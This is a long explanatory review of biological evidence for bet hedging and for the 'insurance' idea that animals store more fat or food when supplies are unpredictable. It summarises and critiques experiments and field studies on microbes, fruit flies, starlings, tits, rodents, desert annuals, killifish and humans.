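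Cells of the photosynthetic bacterium *Synechocystis* also vary in how much PHB they hold. In *On the Role and Production of Polyhydroxybutyrate (PHB) in the Cyanobacterium Synechocystis*, researchers separated high producers from low producers, and the descendants of both groups were as mixed as the original population. The researchers interpret this as bet hedging. The result rules out inherited differences, but plain noise in PHB production would have had the same effect. The evidence for bet hedging in *Sinorhizobium* is stronger because Ratcliff and Denison measured how well each type survives, but it still lacks an experiment in which mixed lineages compete with all-grower and all-persister ones through famines of varying length.

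### Fruit flies that disagree about light and warmth

Hedging is harder to test in animals because they breed more slowly and are harder to copy exactly. For *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* (2015), Kain, Zhang and colleagues bred a line of fruit flies from a single female caught in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They put each fly in a tube that was half lit and half shaded, shook the tube every ten minutes, and recorded where the fly settled, 24 times in all. In another device, flies chose between warmer and cooler places. Some flies strongly preferred light or warmth and others shade or coolness, and their preferences varied more than chance would produce.

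The researchers compared two explanations in a simulation based on local weather records. In one version, flies inherited their mother's temperature preference, so the population adapted to the current season. In the other, each fly received a random preference. Random preferences generally did better, because flies that inherit a liking for warmth from survivors of a cool spring are badly suited to a hot summer. Inheritance did better when a whole season was unusually warm or cold. The model predicted that real preferences would not be heritable, and breeding tests confirmed this. But preferences that arise from developmental noise wouldn't be heritable either, so the tests can distinguish hedging from inheritance but not from noise.

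The best strategy also depends on how quickly the environment changes. In 2026, *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* reported simulations that compared bet hedging, in which individuals have fixed differences, with preferences that drift during an individual's life. Drift worked better than bet hedging when conditions fluctuated faster. When they fluctuated very fast, the best strategy was for every individual to be suited to average conditions, with no variation.

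If variation among flies is a form of bet hedging, flies from less predictable climates should vary more. Krams, Krama and colleagues tested this in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* (2021), using the offspring of wild flies from Finland and Kenya, raised in identical conditions. Each fly chose between a lit and a dark passage 40 times. Among 255 untreated Finnish flies, the spread of preferences was about 65% wider than chance would produce, and among 256 Kenyan flies it was about 30% wider. The brain chemical serotonin seems to suppress the variation. Finnish flies varied less when fed a substance from which the body makes serotonin, and Kenyan flies varied more when fed a drug that blocks its production.

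Krams and colleagues say this work meets Simons's first three grades: a candidate trait, a difference in how variable the two environments are, and a mechanism that may have a genetic basis. They describe the fourth, an effect of the preferences on fitness, as speculation. Even the claim about climate is open to doubt, because Finland and Kenya also differ in day length and in what flies eat, and one region of each kind is too few to tell which difference matters. The Finnish and Kenyan flies were also startled before they chose. According to Kain and colleagues, agitated flies probably head for light to escape predators, while resting flies choose between sun and shade to control their temperature. Hedging did better in a simulation about temperature, so the two studies support each other less than they first appear to.

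### From the flask to the field

The experiments with the bacteria and the fungus show that bet hedging can evolve, and the fungus experiment also shows that the amount of hedging can change with the risk. Because the experimenters imposed the bad years or the rule against common types, the results do not show how often natural conditions favor bet hedging. Beaumont and colleagues think that an immune system, which attacks the forms of a pathogen it has already met, may impose selection much like that in their experiment, and many pathogens do switch their surface molecules at random. In a pond or a field, though, a hedger usually has to survive competition with faster-growing specialists during long runs of ordinary years, and the bottleneck in the bacterial experiment removed that competition.

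We can't estimate from Simons's survey what share of organisms hedge either, because biologists study traits that already look like hedges. The survey's 100 candidates from 16 phyla show only how widely the idea might apply. To estimate the share, biologists would need the second and sixth grades of evidence from wild populations, which cover how often bad years come and whether the organisms living through them vary by the right amount.

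## Experiments with unpredictable food

The insurance hypothesis is easier to test than bet hedging because it predicts what an individual animal will do within its lifetime. An experimenter can make food unreliable for some animals, keep it reliable for others, and weigh them all a few weeks later. Biologists have done this mostly with birds, and most thoroughly with European starlings.

### Starlings that miss meals

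In *Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance* (2021), Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues kept 69 young wild-caught starlings in four indoor aviaries for 19 weeks. Two aviaries always had food. In the other two, automatic feeders withheld food for five hours of the 15-hour day, five days a week, starting at a random time. These birds lost about a quarter of their weekly feeding time.

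By the last week, the birds with unreliable food were about 2.1 grams, or 2.7%, heavier than the others. But the gap had fluctuated. It was only 0.1 grams in weeks 5 and 8 but 1.8 grams in week 14, and the average gap over the whole experiment could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Fat scores gave clearer evidence. On a scale from 0 to 8, the birds with unreliable food averaged 3.6 and the others 3.1. The examiner knew which group each bird was in, but a second examiner who didn't know gave similar scores to a sample of 14 birds.

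The heavier birds didn't seem to eat more. They ate about 10.0 grams of food a day, compared with 10.5 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers weighed leftovers only from Monday to Thursday, and all the birds had unlimited food at weekends, when the deprived ones could have caught up.

Bateson (2021), in *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, measured food consumption daily in four shorter experiments with six starlings each. In three of them, which used the same six males, the food hopper closed for 12 randomly chosen 20-minute periods each day. In the fourth, six females had to peck a lit key to get ten seconds of food. At first every peck produced food, then 40% of pecks did, then 20%. The females pecked more often and ate faster when food was available, but not enough to make up for the lost food. Across the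 four experiments, the birds ate about 13% less after the food became unreliable but weighed about 3% more at dusk.

The 3% figure probably overstates how much fat the birds gained, because dusk weight includes food in the gut. Dawn weight is a better guide to fat, and it rose by only 0.5 grams, which could be chance. The experiments also had no comparison group, since every bird had a week of reliable food and then switched to unpredictable food. When reliable food returned in two of the experiments, the birds still ate less than they had at the start. Bateson takes this as a sign that they recover slowly from food insecurity, but their appetite might have drifted down anyway.

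The pattern of the gains fits the insurance hypothesis better than their size does. Birds gained more if they were light to begin with, and more when six birds shared two feeding stations than when two birds shared one station. Light birds have the least protection against a shortage, and competition makes food less reliable.

### How to keep weight on with less food

An animal that eats less without losing weight must be absorbing more energy from its food or using less. Bateson tested whether the starlings absorbed more by burning their dried droppings and measuring the heat released. The droppings contained about 1% less energy per gram when food was unreliable, so the birds were absorbing slightly more, but far too little to make up for eating 13% less. Video recordings showed no consistent increase in the time they spent roosting. By elimination, the starlings probably used less energy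 to maintain their bodies, although nobody measured that directly.

Bateson's main measure of efficiency, dawn weight divided by the previous day's food, rose by about 18%, with increases in all four experiments. Most of this rise comes from the birds eating less, because a bird that holds its weight on 13% less food scores 15% higher. The experiments therefore consistently show that starlings can maintain their weight on less food for a week or two, but it is less certain whether they also add fat.

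Andrews and colleagues looked for signs that the birds were saving energy on maintaining their bodies. They plucked a tail feather from each starling and measured how fast it grew back. The regrowing feathers averaged 53.9 millimetres in the birds with unreliable food and 56.2 in the others. The researchers also measured telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten with age and stress. At the long end of the range, telomeres were shorter in the birds with unreliable food, though the difference in average length could have been due to chance.

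The feather result is more convincing than the telomere result, because the gap in average telomere length was widest after two weeks and narrowest after fourteen. A steadily accumulating loss would have widened the gap over time. But other birds also save resources when food is unpredictable. According to Bateson and Pepper, black-capped chickadees put on fat and cut back the most resource-intensive parts of their immune response.

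If starlings do economise on repair, fat has a drawback besides the danger from predators. Andrews and colleagues point out that an animal with a limited energy supply has to divert energy from other uses to build a reserve, so both building and carrying the reserve can be harmful.

The best direct evidence that birds lower their energy use comes from great tits. *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism to the risks* (Broggi and Nilsson, 2023) describes an experiment on 56 of them caught near Lund, Sweden, in winter. Each bird went through two treatments lasting five or six days. In one, the researchers simulated a risk of starvation by halving the food, cutting it to a quarter for the last two days, and taking the tray away for up to four hours at unpredictable times. The other simulated predators with a model merlin flying over the cage, a stuffed stoat and sparrowhawk on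 the roof, recorded alarm calls, and people chasing the birds or banging on the walls.

The birds' basal metabolic rate (the energy an animal uses while resting with an empty stomach at a comfortable temperature) was about 7% lower after the starvation treatment and unchanged after the predator treatment. Neither treatment changed the birds' weight, although the theory predicts that tits should get fatter when food is unreliable and leaner when predators are around. Broggi and Nilsson suggest that different kinds of predator may call for opposite responses, which could have cancelled out. For starvation, they argue that birds with a few days to adjust may prefer to use less energy. But the starvation treatment also reduced the amount of food, so the slower metabolism could be a response to having less food rather than to its unpredictability.

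### When animals don't get fatter

Bateson and Pepper list great tits, greenfinches, tufted titmice and black-capped chickadees as species that have gained weight on unpredictable food. Great tits gained weight in an older experiment but not in the 2023 one. Hooded crows didn't respond in the one experiment on the list, and zebra finches didn't gain weight in either of two experiments.

Andrews and colleagues cite one study in which zebra finches accumulated DNA damage faster under a feeding regime much like the starlings', and another in which long-term exposure to such a regime lengthened zebra finches' lives. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the birds might have been trading reproduction for survival. If so, slower repair isn't a reliable sign of a shorter life.

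Zebra finches may respond weakly because fat is more harmful to them than to starlings, but that explanation would need separate evidence. Bateson and Pepper say that most species have been tested in too few comparable experiments to show whether the differences between species are real.

Starlings don't always gain weight when food is unpredictable. In one experiment, an unpredictable 29% cut in daily feeding time made them heavier, but in another, a 40% cut made them lighter. The second group probably couldn't get enough food to build the reserve it was aiming for, as in Nettle and colleagues' model.

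However, the percentage of time lost can't be the whole explanation. In three of Bateson's experiments the hopper was closed for four hours of a roughly ten-hour day, which is also about 40%, and the pooled results still showed a gain at dusk. Those closures were short, with food available in between, so the birds could refill often. The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers worked out in advance how severe a shortage must be to turn a gain into a loss.

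### Scarcity, variability and uncertainty

Taking food away at random can reduce the total amount an animal eats, makes its meals less regular, and leaves it unable to tell when the next gap will start. The insurance hypothesis is mainly about the last of these effects, but most experiments combine them. Andrews and colleagues did so deliberately, because hunger in the wild usually involves all three.

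Bateson and Pepper describe several attempts to isolate the effect of uncertainty. In one, some starlings lost their food for the second half of every hour, while others had a 50% chance of losing it in any half hour. The second group gained more weight. But they sometimes went two or three half hours in a row without food, and a longer gap is a reason to carry more fat even when it is predictable. In the experiment with the 29% cut, the gap always lasted four hours, and starlings gained as much weight when it came at the same time every day as when the time was random. A third experiment dimmed the lights for half an hour before food disappeared. Birds with this warning gained about as much as birds for which dimming didn't predict the loss of food, but there was no sign that the warned birds had learned the connection.

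In *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) solved the learning problem with a more noticeable signal. Sixteen starlings lost their food for five hours on half the days of a 32-day experiment. On some days, the inside of the food bowl was green instead of black for an hour. For eight birds, green always came just before the food was removed, and for the other eight it was unrelated to the removals. Both groups had the same schedule of gaps and saw green equally often, so they differed only in whether green predicted a gap.

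The birds with a useful signal learned it, but they ate less during the warning hour, although the researchers had predicted they would eat more. They then lost less weight while the food was gone and ate less when it came back. Parker and colleagues infer that the warning led the birds to lower their metabolism before the shortage began. The warning therefore seems to have reduced their need for a reserve.

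The evidence that uncertainty itself made birds fatter is weaker. Both groups gained weight at about the same rate, an average of 1.4 grams or 1.9% over the experiment. The uninformed birds were heavier overall in a statistical model that allowed for how recently each bird had gone without food. But if uncertainty caused extra fattening, the two groups' weights should have diverged over time, and they didn't. Parker and colleagues think that weighing the birds only every three or four days may have hidden the difference. No group had constant access to food, so the experiment can't show how much weight the birds would have gained with it.

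Unlike the starlings in the earlier experiments, these birds ate more as time went on, by about 18% over the 32 days. This fits a rival explanation of the weight gain from Anselme, Otto and Güntürkün. In *How unpredictable access to food increases the body fat of small passerines*, they propose that uncertain rewards make animals more eager to search for food, so they forage harder, eat more and get fatter. Bateson's starlings did peck harder, but they ate less. Parker and colleagues' birds lost food less often, so they had more chance to act on a bigger appetite. Starlings can probably use both methods, and which one they use may depend on how much food they can get.

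Experiments with rodents can control the total amount of food more easily. Myers, Majewski and colleagues (2022), in *Chronic Experience with Unpredictable Food Availability Promotes Food Reward, Overeating, and Weight*, fed two groups of female rats the same total amount. One group got four equal meals a day, while the other often couldn't predict how large a meal would be or whether it would come at all. When both groups later had unlimited food, the rats with a history of unpredictable meals gained more weight. Scarcity can't explain the difference, since the totals were equal, but irregularity could, because the unpredictable meals were also uneven. The extra weight gain came only after the unpredictable feeding had ended, which Bateson and Pepper suggest was because all the rats had been on slightly short rations until then.

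Gil, Lund and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Food insecurity promotes adiposity in mice* (2025). They put male mice on a repeating cycle of one day without food, one day of unlimited food and three days at 95% of normal rations. After four weeks the mice had eaten 7.5% less than a group with constant access to food and weighed about the same, but they had 49% more fat than at the start and 5% less lean tissue. Females on a similar schedule gained 26% more fat. Males on a high-fat diet gained no more fat with the schedule than without it.

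The mouse experiment is good evidence that going without food can increase fat, but poor evidence about uncertainty, because the schedule Gil and colleagues call unpredictable kept repeating the same sequence. Most of the effect seems to come from the fasting days. A group that fasted one day in six gained 45%, nearly as much as the 49% in the main group, while a group on a constant 5% cut in food gained 20%.

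The mice don't support the mechanism inferred for starlings either. In metabolic cages, their energy use fell on fasting days but rose during the days of mild restriction, and over the four weeks it was no lower than that of control mice. Eating less, spending as much and gaining fat don't add up unless the mice extracted more energy from their food or lost less of it in urine, and Gil and colleagues mention both possibilities. (Breaking down muscle frees some energy, but much less per gram than fat stores.)

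If a mouse can increase its fat by half without getting heavier, the birds that didn't gain weight may still have responded to the risk. Broggi and Nilsson weighed their great tits but didn't report their fat, so the tits could have changed their body composition in the same way.

### Food insecurity in people

Surveys measure food insecurity by asking whether people have recently run short of food, gone without meals or worried about affording enough. Nettle and colleagues pooled such surveys and found that the odds of being overweight or obese were about 21% higher for people with food insecurity, and about 50% higher among women in high-income countries. A 50% increase in odds is a smaller increase in the percentage of people. If 60% of food-secure women were overweight or obese, 50% higher odds would mean that about 69% of food-insecure women were.

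The association is larger than the effect of carrying a risk variant of FTO, a gene well known for its link with body weight. But it doesn't show that uncertainty causes people to store fat, because poverty could cause both the uncertainty and the extra fat. People with little money run out of food more often. They also tend to buy cheap, energy-rich food, and may have less time for exercise and more trouble sleeping. Their diet, lack of exercise or poor sleep could raise their weight even if they had no inherited tendency to store fat in case of famine.

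*Household Food Insecurity Is Associated With Higher Adiposity Over Time Among Adolescents* followed 222 young people in Louisiana for two years and adjusted for household income relative to the poverty line, the mother's education and other factors. Waists grew by an average of 8.0 centimetres among those from food-insecure homes and 3.9 among the rest. Body fat percentage rose by 1.8 percentage points in the food-insecure group and fell by 1.2 in the other. The adjustment makes it less likely that income alone explains these differences, but two families with the same income can differ in their debts, rent and job security, all of which affect how often they run out of food.

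Such studies can also miss a real effect, because questionnaires measure food insecurity imprecisely and measuring change means using them at least twice, which adds error. Bateson and Pepper therefore largely discount studies that found no link between becoming food insecure and gaining weight.

The sex difference isn't universal. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, a survey in an upper-middle-income country, links severe food insecurity to obesity with no significant difference between men and women. One suggested cause is a shift towards bread and energy-rich snacks. A cheaper diet could produce this pattern without an insurance mechanism, though people could also have evolved to prefer energy-rich food when supplies seem uncertain.

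It is also unclear how food-insecure people gain weight. In surveys, food-insecure women generally report eating no more than other women, and sometimes less. That resembles the starlings, but people often report less than they eat, and heavier people do so more. In a laboratory study, American adults spent three days in a residence with free vending machines, and those with food insecurity ate about 700 kilocalories a day more than the others. A later study measured people's energy use over 24 hours in a sealed chamber and found no difference between the groups, but most of the participants were men and the chamber left little room for activity. The survey and vending machine results could both be right if food-insecure people would like to eat more but can't afford to at home.

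Nobody has randomly assigned people to months of real food insecurity, but researchers have tested parts of it. Bateson and Pepper describe trials in which women ate six meals a day at fixed times for two weeks and three to nine meals a day for another two weeks, with the same total energy intake in both periods. On the irregular schedule, their bodies used less energy to process food, which would cause weight gain if it lasted and nothing else changed. The women didn't gain significant weight in the two weeks. They knew their schedule in advance, so the trials tested irregular eating without uncertainty.

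Other experiments led participants to expect scarcity without changing their meals. Participants watched a video about climate change causing food shortages, or one unrelated to food, and then rated different foods. In three experiments, women who saw the first video showed a stronger preference for energy-rich foods. This supports the idea that people respond to a threat before going hungry, as someone building a reserve would have to. But a preference expressed minutes after a video doesn't show that body fat would change, and the researchers didn't test whether the preference lasted or affected what people ate.

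### Should a hungry animal gamble?

The insurance hypothesis concerns how large a reserve an animal should build. A related theory concerns what an animal should do when its reserve is about to run out. Suppose a bird needs five more seeds to survive the night and has time to visit one more patch. One patch always holds four seeds, while another holds either eight or none, with equal probability. Both average four, but the bird will starve if it chooses the safe patch and has an even chance of surviving if it gambles. If it needs only three seeds, the safe patch guarantees survival and the gamble halves its chances.

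This is the energy-budget rule, which the biologist David Stephens derived in 1981. An animal that can expect to meet its needs should choose the steadier food source, and one that can't should choose the more variable source. For a bird that makes many small finds in a day, the total is roughly normally distributed, and its chance of survival is

Φ((M − R)/S)

where M is the amount it expects to find, R is the amount it needs, S is the standard deviation of the total, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When M is above R, a smaller S improves the bird's chances. When M is below R, a larger S does. If the bird needs 100 units and expects 90, raising S from 5 to 20 increases its chance of survival from about 2% to 31%. If it expects 110, the same change lowers its chance from 98% to 69%.

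Early experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues supported the rule, and it became influential. It is appealing because it explains both caution and gambling with a single aim, avoiding starvation. But in 2013 Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed the published tests and found that most didn't show the predicted switch. The share of failures had also grown over time. Journals probably favour positive results, so the rule's full record may be even worse.

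Kacelnik and El Mouden also concluded that no one should have expected the earlier experiments to support the rule, mostly because the theory assumed the animals knew all the probabilities. A real bird has to learn them from a limited number of visits. The two researchers proposed replacing that assumption with models of how animals learn and perceive quantities. Such models could draw on Weber's law, the finding that the smallest difference an animal can notice grows in proportion to the quantity.

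An animal might prefer variable options without calculating its risk of starvation. In an experiment that Anselme and colleagues describe, starlings could get five items of food after a fixed delay of 20 seconds, or after a delay that was equally likely to be 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. They preferred the variable delay, although it averaged 31.5 seconds and so brought food more slowly in the long run. This may be because food feels much more valuable when it comes quickly. If a bird averages the rates of food per second for the two possible delays, the variable option looks about four times as good as the fixed one.

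Hunger can still influence these choices. In a related experiment, starlings liked a variable delay more when the short and long waits came in an unpredictable order than when they alternated, especially when the birds were hungry. But hunger strengthened a preference the birds already had. The energy-budget rule instead predicts that a well-fed animal should prefer the steady option and switch to the variable one only when it expects to get less food than it needs.

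## Field observations of hedging, fat and food stores

Field biologists compare species, places or decades that differ in risk and check whether dormant seeds, body fat or hidden food differ too. They can't set the risk for a desert plant or a flock of wild tits, as an experimenter with a feeder can by deciding how unreliable a starling's food will be. Their results are messier than those from aviaries, but they come from conditions closer to those in which the behaviour evolved.

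### Seeds that wait another year

If desert annuals hedge their bets, a species whose seedlings thrive in some years and fail in others should keep more of its seeds in the ground. The ecologist Lawrence Venable tested this in 2007 with more than two decades of records on ten species near Tucson. He measured success as the chance that a germinated seed survived to reproduce, multiplied by the number of seeds each survivor produced. According to the Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks*, a summary of this work, the species whose success varied most from year to year germinated the smallest share of their seeds. They were also the most sensitive to rain during the growing season.

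That result is in the predicted direction, but Simons's top grade of evidence also requires the predicted amount. Gremer and Venable examined this in 2014. Their later study of twelve species showed that the predictions match field observations fairly well, though the observed germination fractions are often lower than predicted.

Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, set a harder test by comparing 20 populations of one winter annual, *Clarkia xantiana*. Populations of one species differ in fewer ways than ten separate species do, so a misleading link is less likely. They used 15 years of survival and reproduction records and three years of field germination experiments.

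Delayed germination improved long-term growth in only 7 of the 20 populations. The best germination fractions were two to five times the observed ones, and populations that faced more risk didn't leave more of their seeds dormant. If bet hedging were the only reason for dormancy, these plants would be leaving far too many seeds dormant.

The error is in the same direction as in the desert, which suggests that something else also keeps seeds in the soil, possibly competition. In the model that Siegmund and colleagues used, a seedling does equally well among many neighbours or few. If crowding reduces each plant's yield, extra seedlings add less to the total yield and the best fraction of seeds to germinate is lower.

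Competition can also produce variation in long-lived plants, which should have little need to hedge because good and bad seasons partly average out over an adult's life. *Seasonality and competition select for variable germination behavior in perennials* (Ten Brink, Haaland and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of plants in the southeastern United States in which annuals were not detectably more likely than perennials to make distinct kinds of seed. In the paper's own model, each plant produces some seeds that sprout during scattered rains in the dry season and others that wait for the wet season. Early seedlings die if the rain stops, but if it continues, they have a head start in competing for space left by dead adults.

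In the simpler version of the model, if the relative advantage of sprouting early doubles with each extra unit of dry-season rain and halves with each missing unit, and surpluses and shortfalls are equally likely, the stable mixture is half early seeds and half late ones, however long the adults live. In a more detailed simulation, shorter adult lives could lead plants to spread their germination less, because more deaths leave more space and reduce competition. Classic bet-hedging theory predicts the opposite. A plant with variable seeds may therefore be hedging against drought, competing with its neighbours, or both.

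### Fish that live in puddles

Annual killifish live in pools that dry out every year. The adults die, but their eggs survive in the mud until the rains return. If an egg hatches after the first shower, its pool may soon dry up again, so we might expect species from places with erratic rain to vary more in how fast their eggs develop.

For *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* (2021), Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues bred seven species from Africa and Latin America and kept the eggs at three temperatures. They timed 614 eggs from laying until the embryo's eyes darkened, which happens after the main period of dormancy. Development time varied more in some species than in others, but the researchers found no clear link between this variation and how much early wet-season rainfall varied from year to year where each species lives.

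The study is weaker evidence against bet hedging than its title suggests. Variation in the eggs rose by an estimated 0.08 percentage points for each percentage point of variation in rainfall, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to 1.13. That interval includes both a strong link in the predicted direction and a fairly strong one in the opposite direction. Six of the seven species come from places where rainfall varied by 27% to 78% of its average, and the other comes from a place where it varied by 258%, so the study provides little information about the range in between.

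The rainfall measure is also doubtful. Two of the Brazilian species live in the same areas, and their eggs took similar times and varied by similar amounts. Yet in the weather records, which come from sites less than a degree of latitude apart, rain is almost three times as variable for one species as for the other. If the fish experience much the same weather, bet hedging would predict similar eggs.

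Rowiński and colleagues also suggest that they may have measured the wrong trait. An earlier study of two African species found no difference in development times between populations, but fish from drier regions had a larger share of fast-developing embryos. The fish may hedge through how many eggs skip dormancy rather than how long each egg takes to develop.

### What great tits did when the hawks vanished

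The best field evidence on body fat comes from an accident in the late 1950s, when pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks across much of central and eastern England. Great tits in Wytham Woods, outside Oxford, then became an average of 0.9 grams heavier, according to Brodin. That is about 5% of their lean weight. When the hawks recovered in the 1970s, the tits lost the same amount.

Ringers had caught many of the same tits repeatedly and could see individuals changing weight. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins therefore attributed the change to adjustment by the birds rather than to hawks eating the fattest ones. They also found, in ringing records from the rest of Britain, that tits gained weight in regions that had lost their sparrowhawks but not where the hawks had remained. Because the hawks disappeared and later returned, and other regions provided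 a comparison, this evidence is nearly as good as an experiment.

The tits also gained only 0.9 grams after a large drop in danger, which is roughly what one would expect from the logarithm in the simple reserve equation. If a typical interruption in feeding used up a gram of fat (an invented figure), cutting the added danger of each gram by about 60% would raise the best reserve by 0.9 grams. Wytham doesn't test the case of a reserve with no drawbacks, because great tits without their main flying predator still had other enemies and fat still took energy to carry.

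A much larger data set makes the hawks look less important. *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* (Furness and Robinson, 2018) analysed more than 900,000 captures of blue, coal and great tits between 1965 and 2017. Winter body mass fell in all three species over that period. Great tits lost about 0.019 grams a year, or about a gram in total.

Furness and Robinson then fitted a model with temperature, sparrowhawk numbers and the calendar year. Around the year 2000, an increase of one standard deviation in temperature went with a drop of 0.09 standard deviations in weight, while the same increase in hawk numbers went with a drop of only 0.004. Their figures imply a larger but still small hawk effect of about 0.018 for 1980, when hawks were recovering. Weight fell by a further 0.015 standard deviations each year for reasons the model didn't identify.

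The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the hawk index begins in December 1974 and so misses the disappearance of the hawks and the start of their recovery. The index is also a single figure for England, so it omits the regional differences that made the earlier case convincing. Furness and Robinson suspect that the unexplained trend is due to garden feeders, which make winter food more dependable and so reduce the need for fat. Factors other than fat account for part of the trend. When they allowed for the time of day at which ringers caught the birds, about a quarter of the decline disappeared in the group they checked. The birds' wings also became shorter, and smaller birds would weigh less even with the same reserves.

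Pacific dunlins on the Fraser River estuary in British Columbia went through a similar change, and researchers there also measured fat directly. Peregrine falcons were scarce on the estuary in the 1970s and common by the 1990s. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* reports that dunlins were about 4 grams lighter in November in the later period, and that the few birds examined had 2 to 4 grams less fat. The difference shrank through the winter as the falcons left, and was gone by late March. But the dunlins had also started flying over the sea for about three hours a day at high tide instead of resting on the ground. This flying might have made them lean, or made it worthwhile to be lean, whether or not fat slows an escape.

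*Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk* describes an experiment on wild great tits. Researchers used model sparrowhawks to make the wood seem more dangerous and weighed individual birds automatically through the day. The birds responded by putting off weight gain until later. The researchers concluded that the birds did this more to protect their ability to fly well than to reduce the time they spent exposed to predators.

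Larger birds seem to adjust more. Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, drove a radio-controlled car at captive ducks until they took off. Teal that went through this four times every morning lost an average of 57 grams in a week, while undisturbed teal lost 19. For tufted ducks the figures were 117 and 36 grams. Food was always available, but the disturbed birds ate less. Relative to their size, the ducks lost more than songbirds do in such experiments, perhaps because ducks carry reserves for long cold spells and have more to give up. (Each treatment had only one aviary per species, though, so some of the difference could come from the aviary or the group.)

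### Low-ranking birds and unreliable meals

How much fat a bird carries can depend on its social rank as well as the danger from predators. Dominant birds have a more dependable food supply because they can push others off food. In a Swedish study that Brodin describes, Ekman and Lilliendahl put a perch on an electronic balance near feeders and weighed wild willow tits as they landed. The dominant birds carried about half a gram less fat than the subordinates, even though they had first access to food. That is a large difference in a bird of 10 to 12 grams. When the researchers removed the dominants, the remaining birds slimmed down to the dominants' earlier fat level.

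This supports the insurance hypothesis well, because the birds with better access to food became lighter. If fat depended on appetite and opportunity, they would have become heavier. Krams, in *Rank-dependent fattening strategies of Willow Tit Parus montanus and Crested Tit*, found the same pattern between species. Willow tits rank below crested tits in mixed flocks and were heavier at dusk, and removal experiments confirmed that their rank was the cause.

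The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Lundborg and Brodin (2003), in *The effect of dominance rank on fat deposition and food hoarding*, cite a field study from northern Finland in which subordinate willow tits were leaner than dominant ones. One model predicts that the difference between ranks should disappear when food is scarce, but not that it should reverse. Perhaps the Finnish subordinates wanted larger reserves but couldn't find enough food to build them, as in Nettle and colleagues' model with limited intake.

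Lundborg and Brodin used outdoor aviaries to test whether dominance rank affects willow tits' weight and food hoarding. They observed nine birds twice each, once with a dominant companion and once with a subordinate one. Rank did not significantly affect the birds' weight or the number of seeds they hid, and the researchers saw no point in adding more birds.

The experiment could easily have missed an effect of half a gram. Seven of the birds weighed about the same in both roles, but one was almost 2 grams heavier when dominant and another was almost 2 grams heavier when subordinate. Those two birds alone give the average a margin of error of about 0.7 grams either way. All the birds also had unlimited food for nearly the whole experiment. Lundborg and Brodin suggest that low-ranking birds in the wild may respond to the unreliable meals that come with low rank, not to rank itself. If so,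 the birds in the experiment had no reason to respond.

### How large does a hidden store get?

A willow tit hides 50,000 or more items a year, but its surplus is smaller than that total because a store loses a share of its contents every day, and a larger store loses more.

Suppose a tit hides 500 items a day for 100 days, and half of any stock disappears every 60 days, about the rate that Brodin measured with seeds in Sweden. After 100 days the bird has about 30,000 items left out of 50,000 and is losing roughly 340 a day. If it went on hiding 500 a day forever, the stock would level off where losses equal additions:

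largest possible stock = items hidden per day × half-life / 0.69

That comes to about 43,000 items. With a half-life of 2.5 days, the same effort would never build up more than about 1,800.

If the bird stops hiding food after 100 days and spreads its use of the store evenly over a 150-day winter, it can eat about 74 items a day, or 11,000 in all. It loses the other 39,000. Real stores probably last longer, so the actual losses may be smaller. Even so, the number of items an animal hides can greatly overstate its surplus.

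Hoarding also requires a territory and a good memory, which a count of seeds doesn't measure. Willow tits and other hoarders stay in one territory all winter and defend it in small flocks. In a classic experiment that Brodin describes, marsh tits hid seeds with a plastic cup over one eye. They found the seeds again if the cup stayed on that eye, but did no better than random search if the experimenters moved it to the other, because each eye sends its signals to the opposite side of the brain.

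The hippocampus, a brain region that handles spatial memory, averages 2.25 cubic millimetres per gram of body weight in the most specialised hoarders in the tit family, 1.17 in moderate hoarders and 1.04 in species that don't hoard. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and Brodin suspects that small birds have to trade off this kind of memory against other abilities. Great tits and blue tits, which don't hoard, roam over larger areas in loose flocks and eat almost anything. Great tits are also unusually inventive, and some in Sweden drum on beehives in freezing weather until the bees walk out, then eat them. Both hoarders and non-hoarders survive cold winters, so cold alone doesn't make hoarding necessary.

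The size of an animal's food store can be limited by outside conditions instead of by a target the animal is trying to reach, even when the store is safe and easy to keep. A honey bee colony with empty comb and plenty of flowers will usually go on storing after it has enough for the winter, which gives beekeepers a surplus to harvest. Honey keeps well and the colony can guard its single large store, so the store tends to stop growing when the bees run out of room or flowers. The size of a red squirrel's pile of cones depends heavily on how many cones the nearby trees produce. Canada jays hide perishable food such as meat and berries and rely on cold weather to preserve it, so a warm spell can shrink a hoard that took weeks to gather.

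### Harsh winters or unpredictable ones?

Hoarders seem to store more food where winters are worse. *What's in a mate?*, a study of pairing in mountain chickadees, cites earlier work in which chickadees from higher elevations and latitudes hid more food than those from milder places. The difference persisted in birds that researchers kept under the same conditions, so it is probably at least partly inherited.

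Birds that store food have to find it again, and memory appears to affect their survival. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, tested 227 wild mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada and followed them through their lives. The birds with better spatial memory tended to live longer. *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies* adds that this kind of memory has a strong genetic basis and predicts lifespan particularly at high elevations. Good health might improve both memory and lifespan, so the link doesn't prove that birds live longer because they recover more food. That explanation is more plausible, though, because environmental harshness doesn't drive variation in memory among great tits, which don't hoard food, according to *Great tits who remember more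 accurately have difficulty forgetting, but variation is not driven by environmental harshness*.

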